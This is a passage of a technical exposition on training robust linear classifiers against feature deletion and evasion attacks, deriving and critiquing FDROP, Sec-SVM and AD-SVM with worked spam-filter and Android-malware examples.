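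A later experiment, described by Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis in a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2008), used no artificial deletions. They trained on 4,000 emails from one inbox and tested on 7,500 from three others. The vocabulary of 206,908 words was far too large for the quadratic program, so they used a method that approximates the objective from below with a growing set of linear functions. FDROP with $K=14$ classified 86.63% of the emails correctly, compared with 77.20% for the SVM. This is the most convincing of the results because the difference between training and test data was real, although it was a difference between inboxes. Globerson and colleagues acknowledge that FDROP prepares only for deletions, whereas spammers can also add or respell words.

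*Marginalizing Corrupted Features* (van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues, 2014) argues that the worst case is rare in practice and that existing methods for handling it are slow and complicated. It instead assumes that a known random process corrupts the features, for example by deleting each one with a fixed probability, and minimizes the average loss over all possible corruptions. For squared error, this has a closed-form solution that depends only on the mean and variance of the corrupted features. The average loss is what matters when features are lost at random, as in random sensor failures and Globerson and Roweis's own random-deletion tests. The argument is weaker for spam and malware, where an attacker can look for the features the classifier relies on most.

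### Features with different values

FDROP treats all deletions as equally hard. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, give each feature a value $v_j\ge 0$, which can stand for its importance or for what it costs to obtain. The opponent may delete any set of features whose total value is at most $N$. One of their examples is a diagnosis system that is trained on patients who have had every medical test but later used on patients who lack some results, perhaps because their insurance doesn't cover the tests.

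Let $V(J)$ be the total value of a set $J$ of surviving features, and let $P$ be the value of all features together minus $N$, the least that can survive. In the extended version, Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, minimize the average of the losses $\xi_i\ge 0$ subject to

$$y_i\Bigl(b+\sum_{j\in J}w_jx_{ij}\Bigr)\ \ge\ \frac{V(J)}{P}-\xi_i\quad\text{whenever } V(J)\ge P,\qquad\text{and}\qquad |w_j|\le B$$

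After a deletion that uses the whole budget, the required margin is 1, as in FDROP. After a smaller deletion, the required margin is larger, so the classifier has to be more confident when it has more information. A cap $B$ on every weight also replaces the penalty on $\|w\|_2$. The objective and constraints are now linear, so the problem is a linear program.

As written, the optimization problem has a constraint for every set of features that might survive deletion. Dekel and Shamir reduce it to $O(nd)$ variables and constraints with the same combination of relaxation and duality. When all values are 0 or 1 and $N$ is a whole number, the relaxation is exact. With other values, the opponent faces a knapsack problem. The most damaging features may not fit the budget exactly, so the relaxed opponent can gain by deleting a fraction of a feature, though it never needs to split more than one.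 If the inputs have norm at most 1, a single feature contributes at most $B$, so the relaxation overstates the average loss by at most $B$ and never understates it.

Dekel and colleagues also bound the error on new inputs that the opponent has altered, even though the training data is unaltered. Choose a $\kappa>0$ and let $\hat\ell$ be the fraction of training points whose margin can be brought below $\kappa V(J)/P$ by a permitted deletion. If features lie between −1 and 1, all values are positive and the offset is zero, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every classifier within the cap has an error rate under attack of at most

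$$\hat\ell+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat\ell\beta}{n-1}}+\frac{2\beta}{n-1},\qquad \beta=\ln\frac n\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{d}\ln\max\Bigl(\frac{4PB}{\kappa v_j},\,1\Bigr)$$

The cap enters the bound only through a logarithm, but the sum has a term for every feature, so the bound is loose when there are many features. With 784 pixels of value 1, $N=50$, $B=0.1$, $\kappa=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the last term doesn't drop to 0.1 until there are about 90,000 training points, more than MNIST contains.

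Solving the linear program on MNIST also required a server with 16 GB of memory, a lot at the time. The online variant avoids this by going through the training points one at a time. At each point it finds the most damaging permitted deletion under the current weights. If the loss is positive, it moves the weights of the surviving features a small step towards the correct answer and cuts back any weight that exceeds the cap. The final classifier averages the weights from all the steps. For inputs whose absolute feature values sum to at most 1, the average loss during training exceeds that of the best fixed classifier within the cap by at most $B\sqrt{2(d+1)/n}$.

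The same training also protects against random noise replacing some features, provided the data is redundant. If the noise has mean zero, its effects on the score partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of corrupted features, while the total contribution of the intact features grows in proportion to their number. With enough features that carry similar information, corruption therefore does little more harm than deletion.

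A synthetic test shows how the method limits reliance on a few features. Dekel and Shamir generated 1,000 points with 20 ordinary features and flipped 20% of the labels at random. They then added two features that were exact copies of the labels after flipping, and assigned each a value of 10, against 1 for the others. With one copy deleted from the test data, both the SVM and the linear program made no errors. With both deleted, the SVM's error was 47.7%, close to guessing, because it had put nearly all its weight on the copies. The linear program with $N=20$ had an error of 22%, compared with a best possible error of about 20%.

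On real data the linear program's advantage over FDROP depended on redundancy among the features. In 2008, with 50 training examples and random deletions, the linear program clearly beat FDROP on both spam and MNIST. A year later Dekel and colleagues used an opponent who deleted the most valuable features first, and compared the linear program and its online variant with a faster implementation of FDROP. The three methods performed about equally on Spambase and on a breast cancer data set with 10 features. On two sets of handwritten digits, where neighboring pixels carry much the same information, the linear program and the online variant both did better than FDROP. All three beat the SVM except on the breast cancer data with noisy features, where every method did equally well. The linear program was somewhat more accurate against deletion, and the online variant against noise.

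The digit results depend on the generous assumption that more informative pixels are harder to delete. Dekel and colleagues set each pixel's value according to how much information it carries about the label, so deleting a more informative pixel used up more of the budget. When they set all values to 1, even a small budget was enough to ruin every classifier they tried. They suggest that an engineer could use more reliable sensors for the important pixels, which is reasonable for hardware faults, but a deliberate attacker won't necessarily find informative features harder to change.

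### Why these budgets favor many moderate weights

If every feature lies between 0 and 1, an opponent who changes any $K$ features can move the score by at most the sum of the $K$ largest absolute weights. This sum is a norm of $w$. For $K=1$ it is $\|w\|_\infty$, the largest absolute weight, and for $K=d$ it is $\|w\|_1$. It is never more than $K\|w\|_\infty$, so keeping the largest absolute weight small limits the damage for every $K$. If no absolute weight exceeds $B$, a point with margin $m$ keeps its label when fewer than $m/B$ features change.

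The bound $K\|w\|_\infty$ is the most that an $\ell_1$ budget of $K$ can reduce the margin, and that budget is just enough to change $K$ features completely. When many moderate weights produce the same margin as a few large ones, changing any single feature has little effect on it.

However, even weights do not always make contributions even, as the example with the points $(2,1,1)$ and $(-2,-1,-1)$ shows. The table adds a third classifier, which minimizes $\|w\|_\infty$ while keeping both margins at 1 or more.

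| Classifier | Weights | Share of the margin left after the worst deletion | $\ell_1$ change needed to reach the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | (1/3, 1/6, 1/6) | 1/3 | 3 |
| FDROP, $K=1$ | (1/4, 1/2, 1/2) | 2/3 | 3 |
| Smallest $\|w\|_\infty$ | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | 1/2 | 4 |

FDROP is most robust to deletion because it accounts for the first feature's larger value, which means that deleting it removes more. Equal weights are most robust to an opponent who can raise or lower any feature. The difference matters less when every feature is either 0 or 1, as in many spam and malware detectors, because all the features that are present have the same value.

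Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested the equal-weights idea with an infinity-norm SVM:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \|w\|_\infty+C\sum_i\max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)\bigr)$$

The opponent does not appear in this objective. Demontis and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem by Xu and colleagues about an $\ell_1$ budget that covers the whole training set. Earlier researchers had recommended evenly distributed weights mostly on intuition.

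They compared the infinity-norm SVM with other SVMs on spam, using 200 features that recorded whether words were present, and on malicious PDF files, using 114 keyword counts. In both cases, the opponent knew the classifier and tried to change as few features as possible. The infinity-norm SVM lost accuracy most slowly as the number of changes grew. *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks* (Russu, Demontis and colleagues, 2016) likewise concludes from spam and PDF data that matching the penalty to the attack can greatly improve a linear classifier's security.

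The drawback is that hardly any weight is zero. A classifier with few nonzero weights is easier to interpret, and it runs faster and takes less memory, which matters on a phone. Demontis and colleagues therefore tried a mixture, $(1-\rho)\|w\|_1+\rho\|w\|_\infty$, in which the first term pushes weights to zero and the second evens out the rest. The resulting classifier had much sparser weights but was somewhat less secure.

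They also measured evenness directly, as $\|w\|_1/(d\|w\|_\infty)$, which is 1 when all absolute weights are equal and $1/d$ when only one is nonzero. On the PDF data, this measure predicted security poorly, because the mixture had less even weights than the ordinary SVM but was still more secure. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF file, but removing them might break the file. The attacker can therefore exploit only negative weights, while the measure counts positive ones too.

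### Capped weights in Android malware detection

Sec-SVM, from Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, allows for such differences. It keeps the ordinary SVM objective and adds a lower and an upper bound for each weight:

$$w_j^{\text{lb}}\le w_j\le w_j^{\text{ub}}$$

The bounds on the weights can be tighter for features that are easy to alter. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) notes that suitable bounds depend on the application. Training is barely harder than for an ordinary SVM. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves any weight outside its interval back to the nearest bound.

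Demontis and colleagues applied this to Drebin, a detector that runs a linear SVM on the phone. Each feature records whether an app contains a particular item, such as a permission request, a call to a system function or a network address. They kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features and trained on 30,000 apps at a time, drawn from 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious ones. They used the same pair of bounds for every feature and chose it by cross-validation, giving most weight to accuracy on unaltered apps and some to accuracy under simulated attack.

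Demontis and colleagues measured how much malware each classifier caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. Without an attack, Sec-SVM caught only slightly less than the ordinary SVM. When the attacker knew the weights, the ordinary SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after two feature changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues call this roughly a tenfold improvement, though the ratio is 7.5. The largest absolute weight averaged about 2.5 in the ordinary SVM and 0.5 in Sec-SVM, so a single change could lower the ordinary SVM's score about five times as much.

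An older method evens out the weights by averaging 50 SVMs, each trained on a random 80% of the apps and half of the features. The averaged classifier had the best detection rate without an attack, above 96%, but its largest weight was still about 1, and it lost accuracy faster than Sec-SVM under attack.

The bounds also changed which features the opponent modified. Against the ordinary SVM, it mostly added features typical of benign apps. The bounds selected for Sec-SVM allowed larger weights for features that suggest malware than for features that suggest a benign app, so the opponent did better by removing suspicious features. Removal is harder in practice because it can easily break the app. None of this protects against malware that hides its code from the analysis, and Demontis and colleagues exclude such attacks.

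Capping the weights forces an attacker to change more features, but it can't make up for features that are easy to fake. After enough changes, the altered malware had almost the same features as benign apps, and no classifier could then tell them apart. Demontis and colleagues conclude that detectors need features that are harder to manipulate. They tried this with a Sec-SVM that used only entries in the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions, because an attacker can't simply remove those entries. Even without an attack, it caught considerably less malware than the Sec-SVM that used all the features.

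## The free-range attack: moving each feature anywhere in its range

A deletion budget limits how many features change. AD-SVM, from Zhou and colleagues, lets every feature of a malicious point change at once and limits how far each one can go. In their free-range attack, the limit comes from the range of the feature. If $x_j^{\min}$ and $x_j^{\max}$ are the smallest and largest values that feature $j$ can take, the opponent may change feature $j$ of point $i$ by any $\delta_{ij}$ with

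$$C_f\,(x_j^{\min}-x_{ij})\ \le\ \delta_{ij}\ \le\ C_f\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})$$

The constant $C_f$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.25, the opponent can move each feature up to a quarter of the way toward its minimum or maximum. At 0 there is no attack, and at 1 the opponent can put the point anywhere in the box formed by the ranges.

Zhou and colleagues present the feature ranges as all the opponent needs to know. Knowing the ranges is enough to stay within the limits, but the most damaging permitted move also depends on the signs of the classifier's weights.

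### An opponent on one side only

Since AD-SVM's opponent moves only malicious points ($y=+1$), the objective contains two kinds of loss:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+C\sum_{y_i=+1}\max_{\delta_i}\,\max\bigl(0,\,1-w\cdot(x_i+\delta_i)-b\bigr)+C\sum_{y_i=-1}\max\bigl(0,\,1+w\cdot x_i+b\bigr)$$

Later work on neural networks makes the same assumption. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) observe that real attackers often want only false negatives, such as spam that passes as legitimate mail. They design networks with robustness guarantees for one sensitive class.

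A one-sided opponent, who moves only the malicious points, is weaker than one who moves both classes. Under a norm budget of $\varepsilon$, every malicious point loses $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ of its margin and the legitimate points lose nothing. If the learner raises the offset $b$ by half that amount, each class ends up $\tfrac12\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ short, which is the same problem that a two-sided opponent with a budget of $\varepsilon/2$ would pose. The learner can therefore tolerate twice the budget on a given data set if only one class moves. However, raising $b$ shifts the boundary towards the legitimate class, so borderline legitimate mail is more likely to end up in the spam folder even when nobody is attacking.

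### From the worst-case loss to a quadratic program

Zhou and colleagues first write both kinds of loss as one expression. The factor $\tfrac12(1+y_i)$ equals 1 for a malicious point and 0 for a legitimate one, so the loss of any point is

$$\max_{\delta_i}\ \max\bigl(0,\ 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)-\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w\cdot\delta_i\bigr)$$

The opponent maximizes this by making $w\cdot\delta_i$ as small as the limits allow, which is a linear program when $w$ is fixed. When $w$ is also unknown, Zhou and colleagues call the problem disjoint bilinear. It is linear in $w$ for fixed $\delta_i$ and in $\delta_i$ for fixed $w$, and the limits on $\delta_i$ don't involve $w$.

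As with feature deletion, duality removes the products of unknowns, here $w_j\delta_{ij}$. Let $t_i$ be the damage to point $i$, the most by which the opponent can reduce its margin. The dual has one variable $u_{ij}\ge 0$ for the lower limit on each feature and one variable $v_{ij}\ge 0$ for the upper limit:

$$t_i=\min_{u_i,v_i\ge 0}\ C_f\sum_j\Bigl[u_{ij}\,(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})+v_{ij}\,(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_i-v_i=\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w$$

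No attack can exceed this value. For a malicious point, the damage from a perturbation is $-w\cdot\delta_i=u_i\cdot(-\delta_i)+v_i\cdot\delta_i$. The lower limit caps $-\delta_{ij}$ at $C_f(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})$, and the upper limit caps $\delta_{ij}$ at $C_f(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})$. Every permitted choice of $u_i$ and $v_i$ therefore gives an upper bound on the damage, and by linear programming duality the smallest of these bounds equals the maximum damage.

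Merging this with the minimization over the weights, with a slack variable $\xi_i$ for each hinge loss, gives the training problem

$$\min_{w,b,\xi,t,u,v}\ \tfrac12\|w\|_2^2+C\sum_i\xi_i$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i\ge 1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b)+t_i,\qquad t_i\ge C_f\sum_j\Bigl[u_{ij}(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})+v_{ij}(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\Bigr],$$

$$u_i-v_i=\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w,\qquad \xi_i,\,u_i,\,v_i\ge 0$$

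This is a convex quadratic program, and Zhou and colleagues gave it to a general-purpose solver in this form.

### The solution of the dual

Their derivation stops there. The results below about AD-SVM follow from their definitions but do not appear in their paper.

For a malicious point, the dual requires $u_{ij}-v_{ij}=w_j$. Raising both variables by the same amount keeps the difference but adds to the total, so at the minimum one of them is zero. If $w_j$ is positive, then $u_{ij}=w_j$ and $v_{ij}=0$. If it is negative, then $u_{ij}=0$ and $v_{ij}=|w_j|$. The damage is

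$$t_i=C_f\sum_j |w_j|\cdot\bigl(\text{distance from } x_{ij} \text{ to the harmful end of the range}\bigr)$$

where the harmful end is the minimum for a feature with positive weight and the maximum for one with negative weight. For a legitimate point, $u_i=v_i=0$ and the damage is zero.

Take the toy spam filter with an offset of −1, and suppose that each of its three words occurs between zero and two times per email. The spam email that contains "pills" and "free" once each has a score of 2. With $C_f=0.25$, the attack does the following:

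| Word | Weight | Count in the email | Harmful end | Distance | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | +2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5 |
| free | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 |
| meeting | −1.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.75 |

The total damage is 1.5, which leaves a score of 0.5 and a hinge loss of 0.5.

The altered email contains "pills" 0.75 times and "meeting" 0.5 times, which no spammer can write. At this $C_f$, the budget doesn't permit even one whole-word change. The training is still useful because the classifier's decision depends on the total drop in the score. A real spammer who adds "meeting" once also lowers the score by 1.5, so a filter that withstands the fractional attack on this email withstands that edit too. For word counts, $C_f$ is better understood as a limit on the drop in the score than as a description of permitted edits.

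The solution also shows that the quadratic program is much larger than necessary. Every malicious point has the same $u_i$ and $v_i$, namely the positive and negative parts of $w$. One pair of vectors $p,q\ge 0$ with $w=p-q$ can replace all of them, and the constraint for a malicious point becomes

$$\xi_i\ \ge\ 1-(w\cdot x_i+b)+C_f\sum_j\Bigl[p_j(x_{ij}-x_j^{\min})+q_j(x_j^{\max}-x_{ij})\Bigr]$$

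Zhou and colleagues trained on about 230 emails with 57 features each and on 3,500 web pages with 254 features each. Their program has about 27,000 variables for the emails and 1.8 million for the web pages. The smaller program has about 350 for the emails and 4,000 for the web pages.

Angulo, Anguita and González (2007), in *Interval discriminant analysis using Support Vector Machines*, had already found the same shortcut for a different purpose. Like El Ghaoui, Lanckriet and Natsoulis before them, they wanted to train SVMs on data given as intervals, for instance because the measurements were imprecise. Their first version, based on a theorem about linear inequalities, had $2nd$ variables for $n$ examples with $d$ features. Using the positive and negative parts of $w$ reduced this to $2d$. Training an ordinary SVM on every corner of every box would instead require $2^d$ constraints per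 example, or about 144 quadrillion for an email with 57 features.

Angulo and colleagues treat an exactly known value as an interval of zero width, so their method can mix intervals with ordinary points. AD-SVM's data has this form, with a box around each malicious point and a zero-width box for each legitimate one. The main thing missing from their program is the slack variables, because they assume a linear classifier can separate the boxes.

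### Where the attacked points end up

The worst perturbation moves every feature a fraction $C_f$ of the way to its harmful end. Let $c(w)$ be the point where every feature has reached that end. It is the corner of the feature box with the lowest score. The attacked point is then

$$x_i+\delta_i=(1-C_f)\,x_i+C_f\,c(w)$$

It lies on the straight line from the original point to the corner, so its score is the same weighted average of the original score and the corner's score. In the toy example, the corner is an email with "meeting" twice and neither of the other words. That email scores −4, so the weighted average is $0.75\times 2+0.25\times(-4)=0.5$.

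All malicious points move towards the same corner, and the distances between them are multiplied by $1-C_f$. The highest scores fall the most, but the order of the scores stays the same, so the malicious email that was hardest to detect before the attack is still the hardest afterwards.

At $C_f=1$ the attack moves every malicious point to the corner. No legitimate point in the box has a lower score than the corner, so a classifier that labels the corner as malicious also labels all legitimate mail as malicious. The classes therefore cannot be separated under attack, however far apart they were before it.

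It usually fails well before that. For given weights, let $s_+$ be the lowest score of any malicious point, $s_-$ the highest score of any legitimate point and $s_c$ the score of the corner. After the attack, the lowest malicious score is $(1-C_f)s_++C_f s_c$, and this stays above $s_-$ only if

$$C_f<\frac{s_+-s_-}{s_+-s_c}$$

The numerator is the gap between the classes, and the denominator is how far the lowest malicious point could fall if the opponent could move each feature anywhere in its range.

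In an example with one feature of range $[0,1]$, legitimate values go up to 0.4 and malicious values start at 0.8. A useful classifier gives this feature a positive weight, so the harmful end is 0 and the attack moves the malicious point at 0.8 to $0.8(1-C_f)$. At $C_f=0.25$, the point reaches 0.6 and the best boundary moves from 0.6 to 0.5. At $C_f=0.5$, the point reaches 0.4, the highest legitimate value. At this and any larger $C_f$, no classifier separates the classes under attack, although they are 0.4 apart in the original data.

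Zhou and colleagues mention that one could also let the opponent alter the legitimate points. In this example, the legitimate points would then move towards 1 and the malicious ones towards 0, and separation would already fail at $C_f=2/7\approx0.29$.

### When training gives zero weights

A classifier that can't separate every point may still be useful. But a large enough $C_f$, like an oversized norm budget, makes $w=0$ the best solution to the training problem.

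Suppose the training set has as many malicious points as legitimate ones, and $C_f$ is large enough for the opponent to move the mean of the malicious points onto the mean of the legitimate ones. For any $w$ and $b$, the average margin after this attack is zero, because the two class means have the same score and the labels have opposite signs. The hinge loss is never less than 1 minus the margin, so the average loss is at least 1. Setting $w=0$ and $b=0$ gives a loss of exactly 1 on every point with no penalty on the weights, while any other $w$ gives an average loss of at least 1 plus a positive penalty.

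Conversely, if the legitimate mean of at least one feature is out of the opponent's reach, a small weight on that feature lowers the worst-case loss, so training finds a nonzero $w$. If the opponent can match all the means, training still gives $w=0$ when the classes differ in size, and the classifier always predicts the more frequent class.

The opponent can move a feature's malicious mean onto its legitimate mean once $C_f$ reaches the distance between the two means divided by the distance from the malicious mean to the end of the range on the legitimate side. If the means in the one-feature example are 0.2 and 0.9, the threshold is $0.7/0.9\approx0.78$. Between 0.5 and 0.78, the classifier still uses the feature but can't avoid some loss under attack.

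Results on web spam fit this account. With $C_f$ at 0.7 or 0.9, AD-SVM classified 60.6% of the pages correctly however strong the simulated attack was, and about 60% of the pages in that collection are spam, according to Xi's talk *A Game Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Machine Learning*. On the email collection Spambase, accuracy did not collapse in this way even with $C_f$ at 0.9, probably because some words typical of spam almost never occur in legitimate mail. The legitimate mean for such a word is close to zero, the bottom of its range, so the opponent can match it only when $C_f$ is close to 1.

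The same calculation shows which words the filter can rely on. Suppose every spam email contains "pills" once and every legitimate email contains "meeting" once, and both words have a range of 0 to 2. To match legitimate mail, the opponent must lower the count of "pills" from 1 to 0, the bottom of its range, which requires $C_f=1$. Raising the count of "meeting" from 0 to 1 covers only half the distance to the top of its range, so it requires only $C_f=0.5$. Above $C_f=0.5$, the filter does better without "meeting". On word counts, free-range training therefore tends to reduce the weight on signs of legitimacy more than on signs of spam. This suits spam filtering, where spammers can add harmless words more easily than they can remove the sales pitch, but it is a side effect of ranges that start at zero and extend far above typical counts.

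### How the budget differs from a norm ball

An $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ budget puts a polyhedron, a sphere or a box around each observation, as *A Robust Support Vector Machine Approach for Raman COVID-19 Data Classification* (2025) notes. The free-range budget is also a box, but the observation is generally not at its center. For example, if an email doesn't contain the word "meeting", the attacker can only increase that word's count.

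The closed form for $\ell_\infty$ attacks extends to boxes with a different limit for each feature, as *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) shows. The free-range attack can be split into a step that doesn't depend on the weights and an attack of this kind. With $m$ as the midpoint of the feature box and $r_j$ as half the range of feature $j$, the score after the attack is

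$$(1-C_f)(w\cdot x_i+b)+C_f(w\cdot m+b)-C_f\sum_j r_j|w_j|$$

The first two terms move every malicious point towards the midpoint. The last term is the damage from an $\ell_\infty$ attack whose budget for each feature is proportional to that feature's range. This damage is the same for every malicious point, as it is with a norm budget.

A norm also requires a common unit for the features. If one counts words and another measures the length of an email in characters, the same $\varepsilon$ may be a large change to the first and a trivial one to the second. *CaFA* (2025), which attacks neural networks for tabular data, standardizes its distances for this reason. The free-range budget needs no distance measure, because changing the unit of a feature changes its range by the same factor. (The penalty on $\|w\|_2$ still depends on the units, so AD-SVM as a whole does too.)

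Another advantage is that altered points stay within plausible values. A norm ball around an email can include negative word counts, but the free-range box cannot if its ranges start at zero. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) addresses this problem by constructing perturbation sets for positive data, and tests them by training an SVM on 50 samples from a wine data set.

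However, the budget depends on the ranges, which a single outlier can distort. If one legitimate email contains "meeting" 20 times, the harmful end for that word moves from 2 to 20, and the damage it contributes to every spam email without the word grows tenfold. Zhou and colleagues suggest cutting off such extremes, for example by using the 0.01 and 0.99 quantiles as the ends of the range for a feature with a Gaussian distribution.

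This works less well for text. If fewer than 1% of emails contain a word, both quantiles are zero, and the opponent can't add the word. The opponent also has to raise any feature whose value $x_{ij}$ is below $x_j^{\min}$, even if this makes the email easier to detect, because both limits on $\delta_{ij}$ are then positive for any $C_f$ above zero. With 57 independent features, about two thirds of all points would have at least one value outside its quantile range. Extending the limits to include zero would let the opponent leave such values unchanged.

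Zhou and colleagues point out that $C_f$ can be a vector with one entry per feature, which can represent fixed attributes. If the spammer has to keep the word "pills", its entry is zero. The damage to the toy email then falls from $6C_f$ to $4C_f$, and the email stays on the spam side of the boundary until $C_f$ reaches 0.5 instead of 0.33. Fixed features can also keep the classes separable when all the others can move anywhere. A further extension would use different fractions for increases and decreases, for example for the PDF keywords that attackers can add more easily than remove. The closed form still holds, with each distance multiplied by the fraction for the harmful direction.

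Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, found that training neural networks with budgets that vary between features made malware, credit risk and spam classifiers more robust to realistic attacks than training with uniform budgets. But their budgets were meant to capture dependencies between features, and a box treats each feature separately. The free-range model makes changing a thousand features no harder than changing one, so the attacker can always reach the corner $c(w)$, which for a real spam filter is an email with every harmless word at its maximum count and no suspicious words.

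The model covers every way of modifying the data only at $C_f=1$, where training gives $w=0$, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as general enough to cover them all. *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning* (Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, 2019), written by three of the four original authors, calls free-range training in particular "often too pessimistic".

Li and Vorobeychik (2018) point out that the hinge loss makes this worse. A spammer only needs a score below zero to get an email delivered. At $C_f=1$, the worst-case attack lowers the toy email's score to −4, which gives a hinge loss of 5, whereas stopping just below zero gives a loss of about 1. Training therefore gives up accuracy on legitimate mail to protect against extra loss that would not benefit a real spammer.

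## The restrained attack: moving only part of the way towards legitimate data

The free-range attack pushes spam towards a corner of the feature box that no real email resembles. A more natural aim for a spammer is to make spam look like legitimate mail while keeping enough of the sales pitch to earn money. Zhou and colleagues built AD-SVM's second attack model, the restrained attack, on this idea. The opponent picks a legitimate target $x_i^t$ for each malicious point $x_i$ and can move each feature only towards the target's value.

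Ideally, the opponent would choose the target that gives the most benefit for the least change, but this requires detailed knowledge of the feature space and sometimes of the classifier. Zhou and colleagues therefore also consider simpler targets: the centroid (mean) of the legitimate data, a random legitimate point, or an artificial point generated from an estimate of the legitimate distribution. They used the centroid in their reported experiments and got similar results with random points.

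### How far each feature may move

The limit depends on the relative gap between the feature's value and its target:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{|x^t_{ij}-x_{ij}|}{|x_{ij}|+|x^t_{ij}|},\qquad s_{ij}=C_\xi\,(1-C_\delta\, r_{ij})$$

The opponent may move feature $j$ by any amount between zero and $s_{ij}(x^t_{ij}-x_{ij})$, where $s_{ij}$ is the permitted share of the gap. Both constants lie between 0 and 1. The relative gap is close to 0 when the two values are nearly equal and 1 when one of them is zero or they have opposite signs.

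$C_\delta$ represents the malicious value that a change destroys. A larger $C_\delta$ weakens the attack by reducing the share of the distance to its target that each feature may move, especially for features that are relatively far from their targets. $C_\xi$ scales every permitted move equally, so a larger $C_\xi$ strengthens the attack.

A feature with value 1 and target 0.2 has a relative gap of 0.8/1.2 ≈ 0.67. With $C_\xi=1$ and $C_\delta=0.5$, the permitted share of the distance to the target is also about 0.67, so the feature can move by up to about 0.53, from 1 to 0.47.

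Zhou and colleagues added $C_\xi$ because $C_\delta$ alone can't make the attack mild enough when the classes are close together. In the earlier one-feature example, legitimate values have a mean of 0.2 and go up to 0.4. Even at $C_\delta=1$, a malicious point at 0.5 could move to 0.33, well inside the legitimate range. Zhou and colleagues advise setting one constant and leaving the other at 1. Either constant can vary between features, as $C_f$ can.

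They also write that a larger gap makes the permitted change smaller. This is true of the share of the gap that a feature can cover, but not always of the distance it can move. With a target of 0.2 and the same constants as before, a feature at 0.5 can move by 0.24, less than half as far as the feature at 1, even though its gap is smaller.

If the target lies within the feature ranges and $C_\xi$ is no larger than $C_f$, the free-range attack also allows every restrained move. The restrained attack can still be too strong to train against. At $C_\xi=1$ and $C_\delta=0$, the opponent can move every malicious point onto the legitimate centroid, and training on classes of equal size gives $w=0$.

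### The convex program and its closed form

The objective and the duality step are the same as for the free-range attack, and only the constraints on the damage $t_i$ change. With $e_{ij}=s_{ij}(x^t_{ij}-x_{ij})^2$, which depends only on the data and the two constants, they become

$$t_i\ge\sum_j e_{ij}u_{ij},\qquad (v_{ij}-u_{ij})(x^t_{ij}-x_{ij})=\tfrac12(1+y_i)\,w_j,\qquad u_{ij},v_{ij}\ge 0$$

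The result is again a convex quadratic program. Zhou and colleagues stop here, but the damage has a simple closed form. For a malicious point, the equality constraint fixes $v_{ij}-u_{ij}$ at $w_j/(x^t_{ij}-x_{ij})$. If this ratio is positive, moving towards the target raises the score, and the smallest possible $u_{ij}$ is zero. If it is negative, the smallest $u_{ij}$ is its absolute value. Multiplying by $e_{ij}$ and adding up gives

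$$t_i=\sum_j s_{ij}\,\max\bigl(0,\ w_j(x_{ij}-x^t_{ij})\bigr)$$

Only features whose permitted move lowers the score count. The opponent moves those as far as the limit allows and leaves the others alone.

For the toy spam filter, let the target be the legitimate newsletter that contains "free" twice and "meeting" once. With $C_\xi=1$ and $C_\delta=0.5$, the spam email that contains "pills" and "free" once each changes as follows:

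| Word | Weight | Count | Target | Permitted share | Permitted change | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | +2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| free | +1 | 1 | 2 | 0.83 | +0.83 | 0 |
| meeting | −1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |

The score falls from 2 to 0.25. The opponent doesn't copy the newsletter's extra "free", because that would raise the score. This selectiveness can give the altered email a more legitimate score than the target's. At $C_\delta=0$, the spam email's score falls to −1.5, while the newsletter scores −0.5.

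The program as printed has a flaw that the closed form avoids. If a malicious point already matches its target in some feature, the equality constraint becomes $0=w_j$, and the classifier can't use that feature at all. This happens because Zhou and colleagues multiply the limits on $\delta_{ij}$ by the gap. When the gap is zero, the limits become $0\le 0\cdot\delta_{ij}\le 0$, which any $\delta_{ij}$ satisfies. Suppose "pills" never occurs in the legitimate training mail, so its centroid value is zero. A single spam email without the word then forces its weight to zero, even though the word is an excellent sign of spam. In the closed form, a feature with zero gap adds no damage.

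The shortcut for the free-range program also works here. With $w=p-q$ and $p,q\ge0$, the constraint for a malicious point becomes

$$\xi_i\ \ge\ 1-(w\cdot x_i+b)+\sum_j s_{ij}\Bigl[p_j\max(0,\,x_{ij}-x^t_{ij})+q_j\max(0,\,x^t_{ij}-x_{ij})\Bigr]$$

This holds even if every malicious point has its own target.

### The budget depends on where zero lies

Adding 10 to both values in the earlier example gives a feature at 11 with a target of 10.2. The gap is still 0.8, but the relative gap drops to 0.8/21.2 ≈ 0.04, and the permitted move rises from 0.53 to 0.79. An ordinary SVM can absorb the added constant in its offset, but under the restrained model the constant changes the budget, even though nothing about the opponent has changed.

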